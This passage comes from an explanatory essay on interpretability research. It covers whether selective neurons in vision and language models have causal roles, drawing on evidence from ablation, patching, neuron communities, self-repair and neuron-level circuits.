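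Some of that largest drop will be due to chance, because it is the most extreme of 365 noisy measurements and each class had only 200 test images. But chance doesn't explain why the classes with the largest drops matched the images that activated the unit so well. A test of the year neuron should therefore measure the damage to predictions that follow a year, as well as the average damage over all text.

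Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raise a different objection. Ablation removes a unit from a network whose training assumed that the unit would be there. It can't tell us whether the network benefits from having selective units, or whether it needed to learn them in the first place. So they changed the training, by minimising

$$\text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

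where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the average selectivity of a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was about as accurate as the ordinary one. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. To check whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective linear combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew.

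This bears on the second premise of the argument from pattern to role, that a regularity in a trained network exists because it helps. Ordinary training gave these networks more selectivity than they needed, and in one case the excess hurt performance. An ordinary network may still use its selective units. A network trained with the penalty is a different network, so we have to intervene on a particular model to learn about it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a misleading guide to how networks function, which seems too strong given the results for bedrooms and waterfalls.

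Other experiments that Leavitt and Morcos discuss also had conflicting results. Amjad and colleagues' results matched the original finding when they removed one unit at a time, but selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed many together. Ukita found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more than others, while Donnelly and Roegiest got ambiguous results from removing a well-known neuron that tracks the sentiment of product reviews. Leavitt and Morcos suspect that removing single units partly explains the disagreement, since another unit may serve the same function.

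### Neurons chosen by description

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the descriptions whose scores came up earlier. It checked whether the descriptions were accurate and whether the neurons had the effects that the descriptions implied. The work is a poor guide to how good descriptions are today, because it dates from 2023 and GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, but it is still one of the most direct tests of whether a neuron's role can be inferred from its description.

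To check accuracy, they drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected one set of sentences containing words or phrases that fitted the description and another containing text on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired fitted the descriptions (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 when they paired neurons with random descriptions.

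One of these neurons had the description "years, specifically four-digit years". It fired on 1959 in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, but not on 2003 in another sentence, and it also fired on a sentence about revamping a website. The original scores were a poor guide to such errors. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random passages used for the original score, so the error almost never affects the score.

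Huang and colleagues then tested the neurons' effects by patching. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the activation represents the year, the model should output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the activation doesn't represent the year in a way that the model uses for this task. The actual tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and recalling capital cities, and they used only prompts that the model completed correctly.

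The researchers ranked the neurons in each layer in three ways: by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, by measured selectivity, and at random. Measured selectivity meant high activation on the relevant tokens and low activation on the others in the test prompts. They patched the top 1% of each ranking, then the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer, and counted how often the model gave the answer from the second prompt.

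Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Only descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than chance, and even those did much worse than measured selectivity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest measured selectivity produced 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. So the descriptions were mainly at fault, since the activations helped identify which sets of neurons mattered. The comparison somewhat favours measured selectivity, because it was measured on the test prompts.

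A fifth of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons, though, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This may be partly because they counted an effect only when the model switched to one particular answer. A neuron that raised the probability of 2001 from 1% to 10% would have counted as having no effect, whereas the "an" experiment measured a difference in logits and could detect partial effects. Other neurons may also have supplied the same information. The result shows that a selective neuron in this model rarely, if ever, determined the answer by itself, but not that these neurons contributed nothing.

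### Language-specific neurons

Some neurons in multilingual models fire mostly on one language, and people often assume the model uses them to process that language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) distinguishes this selectivity from necessity. It defines a set of neurons as specific to Vietnamese only if removing the set harms the model's performance in Vietnamese more than in other languages.

Le and Li compared two ways of choosing neurons in the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. An earlier method, LAPE, chooses neurons that are more likely to be active in one language than in others. Their own method, CRANE, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's output. It works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the neurons one layer at a time so that the total stays the same. For each language, it then selects neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated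 in a few texts. This selection only identifies candidates, so Le and Li tested for necessity by setting the chosen neurons to zero and giving the model a multiple-choice exam in each language. They also removed random sets of the same size.

The table shows the proportion of correct answers in each language after removing the neurons chosen for that language.

| Language | Nothing removed | Chosen by activation (LAPE) | Chosen by contribution (CRANE) | Random |
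|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.348 | 0.425 |
| Chinese | 0.347 | 0.341 | 0.331 | 0.317 |
| Vietnamese | 0.372 | 0.383 | 0.223 | 0.360 |

Removing the neurons chosen by activation made almost no difference to exam performance. In all three languages it did less harm than removing random neurons, possibly because the random sets included neurons that are active in every language. LAPE selects neurons for the kind of activation pattern that suggests a role, so the inference from pattern to role failed here. The chosen neurons may still matter for something the exams didn't test, such as writing fluent Vietnamese.

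Le and Li's own sets did more damage, but the damage was not always greatest in the target language. Their score for each result combines two fractions. The first is the drop in the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language. The second is the drop in the target language as a share of the original performance. The score was 0.47 for Vietnamese and 0.33 for English. It was only 0.08 for Chinese, below the 0.15 of a random set, because removing the "Chinese" neurons lowered performance by 0.016 in Chinese and 0.038 in Vietnamese.

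Removing even the successful sets of neurons badly hurt the model's performance in other languages. The exams offer four options per question, so guessing would score about 0.25. Removing the "Vietnamese" neurons reduced the English score from 0.458 to 0.352 and the Chinese score from 0.347 to 0.282. The model lost about half of its margin over guessing in English and two thirds in Chinese. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it, and some of them may simply be important for answering questions.

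The best evidence for a more specific role comes from the chat version of the model, which developers trained further to hold conversations. Le and Li removed the same "Vietnamese" neurons from this version without selecting them again. The Vietnamese score fell from 0.407 to 0.287, while English fell only from 0.472 to 0.443 and Chinese from 0.349 to 0.328.

### Word senses

There is better evidence for the importance of selective neurons in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, where Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They used sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word, and measured how differently each neuron responded to the two meanings. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are a neuron's average activations on the two, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of its activations within each meaning, the measure is

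$$\frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma} .$$

A neuron that averages 6 on the financial sense of "bank" and 1 on the river sense, with a spread of 2, scores (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5. Ait Hou and Hwa called a neuron sense-selective if it scored above 2, and sense-blind if it scored below 0.5 but was more active than the median. In the models for which they report counts by layer, fewer than 1% of neurons in nearly every layer were sense-selective.

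They then replaced the activations of about 50 neurons per layer at the ambiguous word with their averages, in all layers at once. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing the activations of sense-selective neurons changed the predictions 3 to 5 times as much as doing the same to equal numbers of sense-blind or random neurons. In models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

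The sense-blind group controls for activity. Neurons chosen because they fire on a word are active there, whereas many random neurons are nearly inactive there and have little output to remove. Since the sense-blind neurons were active too, activity alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The effect was also fairly specific. In GPT-2, removing the neurons selective for one meaning raised the model's perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a higher value means worse predictions.) Removing the neurons selective for the other meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on the rest. But removing random neurons lowered perplexity on the first group of sentences by 0.64, so a change of 0.55 is not large by comparison.

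Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that the effects are small in absolute terms, with KL divergences of 0.0001 to 0.001. A divergence of 0.001 is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 52% chance of a token. With dozens of neurons removed in every layer, each must have contributed very little on average.

Without using the sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa also identified "form detectors", neurons that fire reliably on one word and much less on others. In GPT-2, 67% of these were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. Their top examples would look the cleanest, since every one would contain the same word. Removing sense-blind neurons changed the model's accuracy in telling a word's two meanings apart by less than 1 percentage point, while removing sense-selective ones reduced it by 8. Someone who saw a form detector fire on "bank" and guessed that it helps the model choose between "loan"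 and "river" would usually be wrong, though it may well help with something else.

### From role to pattern in arithmetic

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose neurons for their effects on arithmetic answers and described their activation patterns afterwards. This is the reverse of choosing neurons for their patterns and then testing their effects, although it can look like stronger support for selective neurons. They gave three Llama 3 models the same sums as equations, word problems and Python code. In each format, they estimated every late-layer neuron's effect on the answer with a first-order formula like the one derived earlier, then measured the top 2,000 per layer exactly by patching each one. They then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

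They tested these shared neurons in three ways, with the main results from the 8-billion-parameter model:

- They replaced every other late-layer neuron with its average. With about 100 to 500 shared neurons left intact in each layer, the model retained nearly all of its ability to add and subtract. Multiplication and division needed more.
- They replaced only the shared neurons with their averages. Performance fell rapidly, while removing equal numbers of random neurons did little.
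- They took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

These results show that the neurons jointly have a role in arithmetic, at least in combination with the attention and earlier layers, which the first two tests did not change. Naganna and colleagues also labelled the neurons by the inputs that activate them most or by the answers they promote. Examples of labels are numbers in a certain range and answers with a certain remainder on division. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, 94% to 100% of the shared neurons received a label in every format.

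So nearly every neuron with a role had a recognisable pattern, but we can't tell from this how many neurons with a pattern have a role. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of neurons have a role in arithmetic and 95% of those have a pattern, while 40% of the rest have a pattern too. Out of 1,000 neurons, about 48 would have both a role and a pattern, and 380 would have only a pattern. About 11% of the neurons with a pattern would then have a role in arithmetic. This percentage depends mostly on how common patterns are among neurons without a role, and studies that begin by selecting neurons for their effects can be done without measuring this.

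The labels were also less stable than the neurons' membership in the shared set. On average, about 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the sets of labels overlapped considerably. A neuron can therefore be part of the same computation in an equation and a word problem, yet appear from its activations to respond to somewhat different things in each.

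### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a value far outside its usual range would probably harm performance drastically, whatever the unit normally does. It also isn't obvious which values are safe. In their CIFAR-10 networks, replacing feature maps with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros, although averages might seem less disruptive.

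Unusual activations are harder to avoid when we change several neurons at once, because each value may be ordinary when the combination is not. Suppose that two neurons always have activations of either 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. If we resample their activations from different passages, both may be 10. A later neuron that fires only when their sum exceeds 15 would then fire, though it never does in normal use, and we might attribute its effect to the neurons we changed.

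Removing neurons can also damage the model in general, which makes it worse at whatever we are testing. When Le and Li removed their "Vietnamese" neurons and had a language model grade the base model's free-form answers out of 10, the Vietnamese grade fell from 1.93 to 1.71. The English and Chinese grades fell further, from 3.23 to 2.13 and from 2.37 to 1.70. We might have concluded from the Vietnamese grade alone that the neurons are for Vietnamese. For the year neuron, we would need to check that removing it makes a closing bracket less likely after "(Novak, 1987" and has much less effect on brackets elsewhere. We should also remove other neurons that are about equally active on the year, to see whether they have the same effect.

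The most disputed problem, dormant pathways, arose in work that patches a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single neuron. Such a patch replaces only the part of the activations along that direction with its value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this can create an effect from two directions that have none in normal use. A disconnected direction varies with the input, but the layer's output weights cancel it out. A dormant direction could affect the output, but it has nearly the same value on both inputs. A patch along the sum of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to change the dormant one, which then changes the output.

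The pair of cancelling neurons in the earlier toy model is an exact example. Call their activations $n_1$ and $n_2$, which are both 2 on X and 0 otherwise. When both rise together, their outputs cancel, so the direction (1, 1) is disconnected. The difference $n_1 - n_2$ would change the logit of token A, but it is always zero, so the direction (1, −1) is dormant. The first neuron alone is the direction (1, 0), which is an equal mixture of the two:

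$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1) .$$

If we patch the first neuron's activation from a passage with X into a passage without X, the probability of A rises from 0.42 to 0.84. If we patch both neurons, the probability doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an equal mixture like this produces the largest illusory effect.

Checking that the new activations are of normal size won't reveal the problem, because the first neuron's patched activation of 2 is a value it often has. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this check also fails for directions in general, because the change along a direction is never larger than the whole difference between the two sets of activations.

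A better check is to patch the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites figures from Makelov and colleagues for a task where the model chooses between two names. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the difference between the names' logits by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP changed it by only about 8%. This check isn't decisive either, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same site.

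In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it can include intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches, though they agree that the examples have been useful to the field.

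Much of this dispute concerns methods that search for the direction with the largest effect, which can easily pick a mixture like the one above. A neuron is a fixed direction, so testing one that we chose in advance for its activations carries less of this risk than picking the neuron with the largest effect out of 98,304. Testing a single neuron can still mislead, as the toy pair shows. The first neuron in the pair has a functional role by the definition used here, but the pair never changes the prediction when the model runs normally, and an experiment on the first neuron alone would not reveal this.

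## What intervening on groups of neurons shows

Experiments on single neurons can also make a neuron look less important than it is. If removing a neuron changes nothing, it is tempting to conclude that the neuron has no role, but other neurons may be contributing the same thing to the prediction. (The null result may also have a simpler cause, such as text on which the neuron doesn't matter.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the year neuron is one of three neurons that each add 4 to the logit of a closing bracket after "(Novak, 1987". Only one other token is plausible there. The bracket's logit is 3 lower than that token's without the three neurons and 9 higher with all of them.

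| Neurons removed | Bracket's lead | Probability of the bracket | KL divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 99.99% | 0 |
| One | 5 | 99.3% | 0.006 |
| Two | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| All three | −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

Removing any one neuron barely changes the prediction. The KL divergences from removing each of the three separately add up to about 0.018, while removing all three at once gives 3.05, over 160 times as much. The neurons don't interact in this example, since each adds 4 to the logit lead whatever the others do. Each removal therefore lowers the lead by 4, but the first is hard to see in the prediction because the softmax turns leads of 9 and 5 both into probabilities near 1.

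A neuron can have a role even if the model predicts the same thing without it. By the definition used here, changing the neuron's activation has to change the prediction, but the definition doesn't specify what state the other neurons should be in. If they always had to stay intact, none of the three neurons would have much of a role, although together they raise the bracket's probability from 5% to almost 100%. A fair test of the year neuron therefore includes removing it along with other neurons that may contribute the same thing.

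### Necessity and sufficiency

A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if removing the group changes the prediction substantially. It is sufficient if the prediction stays much the same when we keep the group and remove other neurons. Both depend on how much change we count as substantial, and sufficiency also depends on which other neurons we remove.

If the model was originally certain of one token, a KL divergence of $D$ means that the token's probability has fallen to $e^{-D}$. A divergence of 0.2 leaves it at 82%, 0.7 at 50%, and 5 below 1%.

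If we count a divergence of up to 0.2 as preserving the prediction and 0.7 or more as disrupting it, the three bracket neurons are necessary as a group, but no single one is necessary, and any two are sufficient. So a group can be necessary even when none of its members is, and a group can be sufficient without being necessary, because a different pair would also be sufficient.

### Finding groups without choosing a task

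Choosing which neurons to test together is hard. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form over 100 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched this model for what they call communities, groups of neurons that affect the same predictions, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

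They began by scoring every neuron on each of ten million prompts. If $n$ is a neuron's activation at the end of the prompt and $\hat{y}$ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next, the score is

$$a = \left|\, n \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial n} \,\right| .$$

This is a first-order estimate of how much the log probability of $\hat{y}$ would change if the activation fell to zero. Such methods are called gradient-based attribution. They are popular because one backward pass gives the slope for every neuron, while ablation needs a separate run for each.

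The estimate can be far too low when the model is confident. In the bracket example, the log probability of the bracket rises by only 0.00012 per unit of logit, so each neuron scores about 0.0005, even though removing all three lowers the log probability by 3.05. Confidence shrinks every neuron's score by a similar factor, so Shilov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the scores only to rank neurons, keeping the five highest in each layer.

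One check of attribution used 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to addition. The 40 neurons with the highest average attribution scores on addition problems included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons. So attribution finds many of the known neurons but misses some.

Shilov and colleagues then built a co-occurrence graph, a network in which two neurons are connected if they often rank in the top five on the same prompts. A raw count would mostly connect neurons that rank highly on many prompts. If two unrelated neurons each rank in the top five on 100,000 of the ten million prompts, they will both do so on about 1,000 prompts by chance. The researchers therefore connected a pair only if its count was at least eight standard deviations higher than expected, or about 1,250 prompts in this example. They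 then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into groups of closely connected neurons, ran it at six settings from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

They tested the groups on another ten million prompts. In each test, they set neurons to zero at the last position of the prompt, within a chosen set of layers, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

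| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Every MLP neuron except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Every MLP neuron except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

The "always on" neurons are 17 neurons that ranked in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. The third test is needed because any group would pass the second test if the tested layers didn't matter to the prediction. Attention and all the other layers keep running during the tests, so a group that passes is sufficient only for what the tested layers contribute.

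### Redundancy after "an"

One group has six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. After "an" has appeared, the group makes words that begin with a vowel more likely, whereas the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large makes "an" itself more likely. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

These prompts show where the group matters but not how often it matters after "an", so Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing the group had little effect on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", presumably because the model can complete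 the familiar phrase in some other way.

The six neurons, together with four that are always on, were also enough to preserve most predictions. When Shilov and colleagues kept only these ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. It was 3.15 when they kept only the four always-on neurons, and 4.99 when they removed only the six. Removing only the six may have had the larger effect because the other neurons in those layers make unsuitable words more likely when the six are missing.

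They then tested every subset of the group on 100 prompts that the full group had passed. In the six layers, they had already set every MLP neuron outside the group to zero, except the four always-on ones. In the table, L14:11888 means neuron 11888 in layer 14.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
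| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

When L14:11888 is the only member left, it brings the divergence down from 4.56 to 0.68, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Someone who tested it only by removing it would conclude that it doesn't matter. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting": the neurons contribute unequal amounts and can partly replace one another.

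Some of the redundancy may come from the softmax, as in the bracket example. Once the model assigns nearly all of its probability to words that begin with a vowel, raising their logits further has little effect.

The subset results come from a network with most of six layers missing. In the intact model, other neurons might also make up for the loss of any one member. They evidently can't make up for the loss of all six members, because removing only those produced the median of 4.99.

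Not every group is redundant. Another group has seven neurons, in four layers between layer 23 and layer 27, and helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. One prompt is a passage about malware that mentions the file Delta.exe and ends with "should check the". The model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without the seven neurons it predicts "location". In the same kind of subset test, removing the neuron L23:6134 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore show that L23:6134 is important but would miss L14:11888. We can't tell from a record of activations which of these two a neuron resembles.

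A third group, with 32 neurons in eight layers, closes brackets, for instance after "class Solution(object" in Python code. If the year neuron belonged to a group of that size that closes the bracket after "(Novak, 1987", we might well see no effect from removing it alone.

### How much text the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups. At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Groups of 16 neurons or fewer were enough to explain at least one layer on about 6.7% of prompts.

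The researchers tried many groups and many sets of layers on each prompt, so some groups will pass by luck. As a baseline, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the group sizes and the layers each group spans. The shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts. The real groups do much better, but most text has no explanation of this kind yet, and even the explained prompts are explained only in part.

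Small groups may still matter on the other 90% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues point out that the search may miss a group because the data contain too few relevant prompts, the attribution scores are wrong, or the algorithm splits the group up. At any one setting, the algorithm puts each neuron in only one group, though a neuron may take part in several computations. The search also looks only at the last position of a prompt, so in "2+5=" it would miss neurons that process the 2 and the 5 where they occur. It would also miss a year neuron whose output affects only later words.

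A language model labelled the groups of neurons found at one setting by function, classing 42.3% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% as suppressing a particular word. Shilov and colleagues present these labels as illustrations that may be inaccurate or too broad. The evidence for the groups' effects comes from the ablations, not from the labels.

### Choosing neurons by activation alone

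An experiment in the same paper bears directly on whether a recurring activation pattern shows that a neuron has a role in next-token prediction. Using one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with different ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer. They kept the rest of the procedure the same, including the three tests.

| How they chose the neurons | Prompts explained |
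|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation only, weighted by the length of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Activation relative to the neuron's usual range | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

A set of neurons that are repeatedly active together, such as across thousands of prompts, is a recurring activation pattern. But groups chosen this way explained slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled groups did. Looking for unusually high activations, which is closer to what people mean by a selective neuron, didn't help either.

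The shuffled groups are a tough baseline because their neurons come from groups that the full score had found and that had explained at least one prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that choosing neurons by activation is worse than choosing from all neurons at random. It also concerns only small groups that must pass a strict test of sufficiency, and a neuron chosen for its activation could still affect predictions without belonging to such a group. We can conclude that being active together is a poor guide to which neurons jointly determine a prediction, and that adding the gradient, which depends on everything after the neuron, makes the search more than three times as successful.

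### Units and the direction they share

Neurons can also be redundant because they all write to the same direction in the residual stream. We can then remove the direction itself. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared removing neurons with removing directions in a 125-million-parameter model with an unusual design. A quarter of each MLP layer's budget goes to units that combine two numbers between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$. These units output $A \cdot B$, which is high when both are high ("A and B"), and $A \cdot (1-B)$, which is high when $A$ is high and $B$ is low ("A and not B"). The rest of the layer is ordinary neurons.

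One unit in the first layer had an easily readable pattern. It was active on very common tokens such as "the", commas and line breaks, and its two outputs separated these from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing the unit's output changed the loss by less than 0.001. Oskin also removed the direction that separates function words from content words from the output of the whole layer, which raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. For a second unit, which tracked the ends of sentences, the same comparison gave a ratio of 228.

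Oskin concludes that in a redundant network, researchers should remove directions instead of units, because removing a unit makes it look less important than it is. He now claims only that such a unit's activity is good evidence that a feature the model uses is present, and no longer that the unit causes a particular prediction.

That claim is weaker than saying the unit has a role. Removing a direction deletes what every unit in the layer writes there, including the ordinary neurons, so the effect could be large even if this unit contributed nothing. A random direction is also a weak baseline, because in a stream with 768 dimensions it usually carries little of what the layer writes. And since the readable units have a form that ordinary MLP neurons lack, the result may not carry over to standard models. It does show that a feature can matter even when the unit has a clear pattern and removing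 the unit has a negligible effect.

### Self-repair

Removing a neuron can also have little visible effect when no other neuron duplicates it, because later layers may partly compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated, and they named this the Hydra effect. They were surprised to see it in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

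Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was rarely complete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

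Part of this comes from the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the size that the normalisation divides by before the head's output is replaced, and $S'$ the size afterwards. If nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and the stream shrinks slightly, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the rescaling makes up nearly two fifths of the loss even if the output of every later component stays the same. The rescaling only amplifies the contributions from the rest of the model, so it doesn't restore the lost information. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

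Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that subtract some of what earlier components add. In the earlier example, a later neuron subtracts 3 of the 4 units that the year neuron adds in the direction of a closing bracket. Removing the year neuron also ends that subtraction, so the net loss is only 1. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of MLP neurons that worked this way, though the neurons differed between prompts. They thought it unlikely that self-repair had a single explanation.

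More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagreed, arguing in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of what looks like repair was happening before researchers removed anything, like the later neuron that was already subtracting 3 units. They gave pairs of statements, one true and one false, to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how strongly each model favoured the right verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect.

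Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core's activations in steps. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. If later neurons switched on only when the core's signal was lost, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead, a later neuron's contribution $E$ to the verdict followed a nearly straight line:

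$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Here "own" is what the neuron contributes when the core is at the halfway point, and $\gamma$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. The lines, fitted at three values of $\lambda$, predicted the contributions at two other values with a median error of at most 9% of the range. The study covered 81 later neurons and other directions that the core could influence. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 had a negative slope, meaning that they counteracted the core.

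This is another reason a single-neuron experiment can show no effect. Suppose a later neuron has an own contribution of 2 and a $\gamma$ of −2. In the normal model, where $\lambda = 1$, the two cancel and its contribution is zero. If we move the core to the halfway point, the contribution becomes 2. Some of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied had no effect on the normal model and became important only when the core changed.

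The study covers one task, and the researchers chose the later neurons because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The proportion that counteracted the core may therefore be unusual. The linear relationship held only within the normal range of the core's activations. The researchers found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two studies looked at different components and tasks.

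The core is evidence that redundancy has limits. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was a single neuron, and replacing its activation with the one from the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply. This clear activation pattern led them to neurons with a large role, but they needed the intervention to establish that role.

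### Circuits built from neurons

A group of neurons that passes these tests affects the prediction, but we may still not know how. To study this, researchers build circuits, which trace the influence of components on one another from the input to the output. Until recently, most researchers built circuits from whole attention heads and layers or from SAE features because they assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful.

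Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge this assumption. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that test agreement between subject and verb. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranking ones as the circuit, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs, then

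$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{nothing}}}{m_{\text{whole model}} - m_{\text{nothing}}} ,$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average activation. Suppose the difference is 6 in the whole model, 1 with nothing intact and 5.5 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed and everything else intact, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. These measures correspond to sufficiency and necessity. But they use logits, which can change a good deal while the prediction hardly changes. A circuit that contained two of our three bracket neurons would leave the bracket almost certain, but its lead would be 5 instead of 9. If the neurons' average activations are close to zero, the circuit's faithfulness is about (5 + 3) / (9 + 3), or 0.67.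 Its completeness is about 0.33, because the third neuron still raises the bracket's logit after we remove the circuit.

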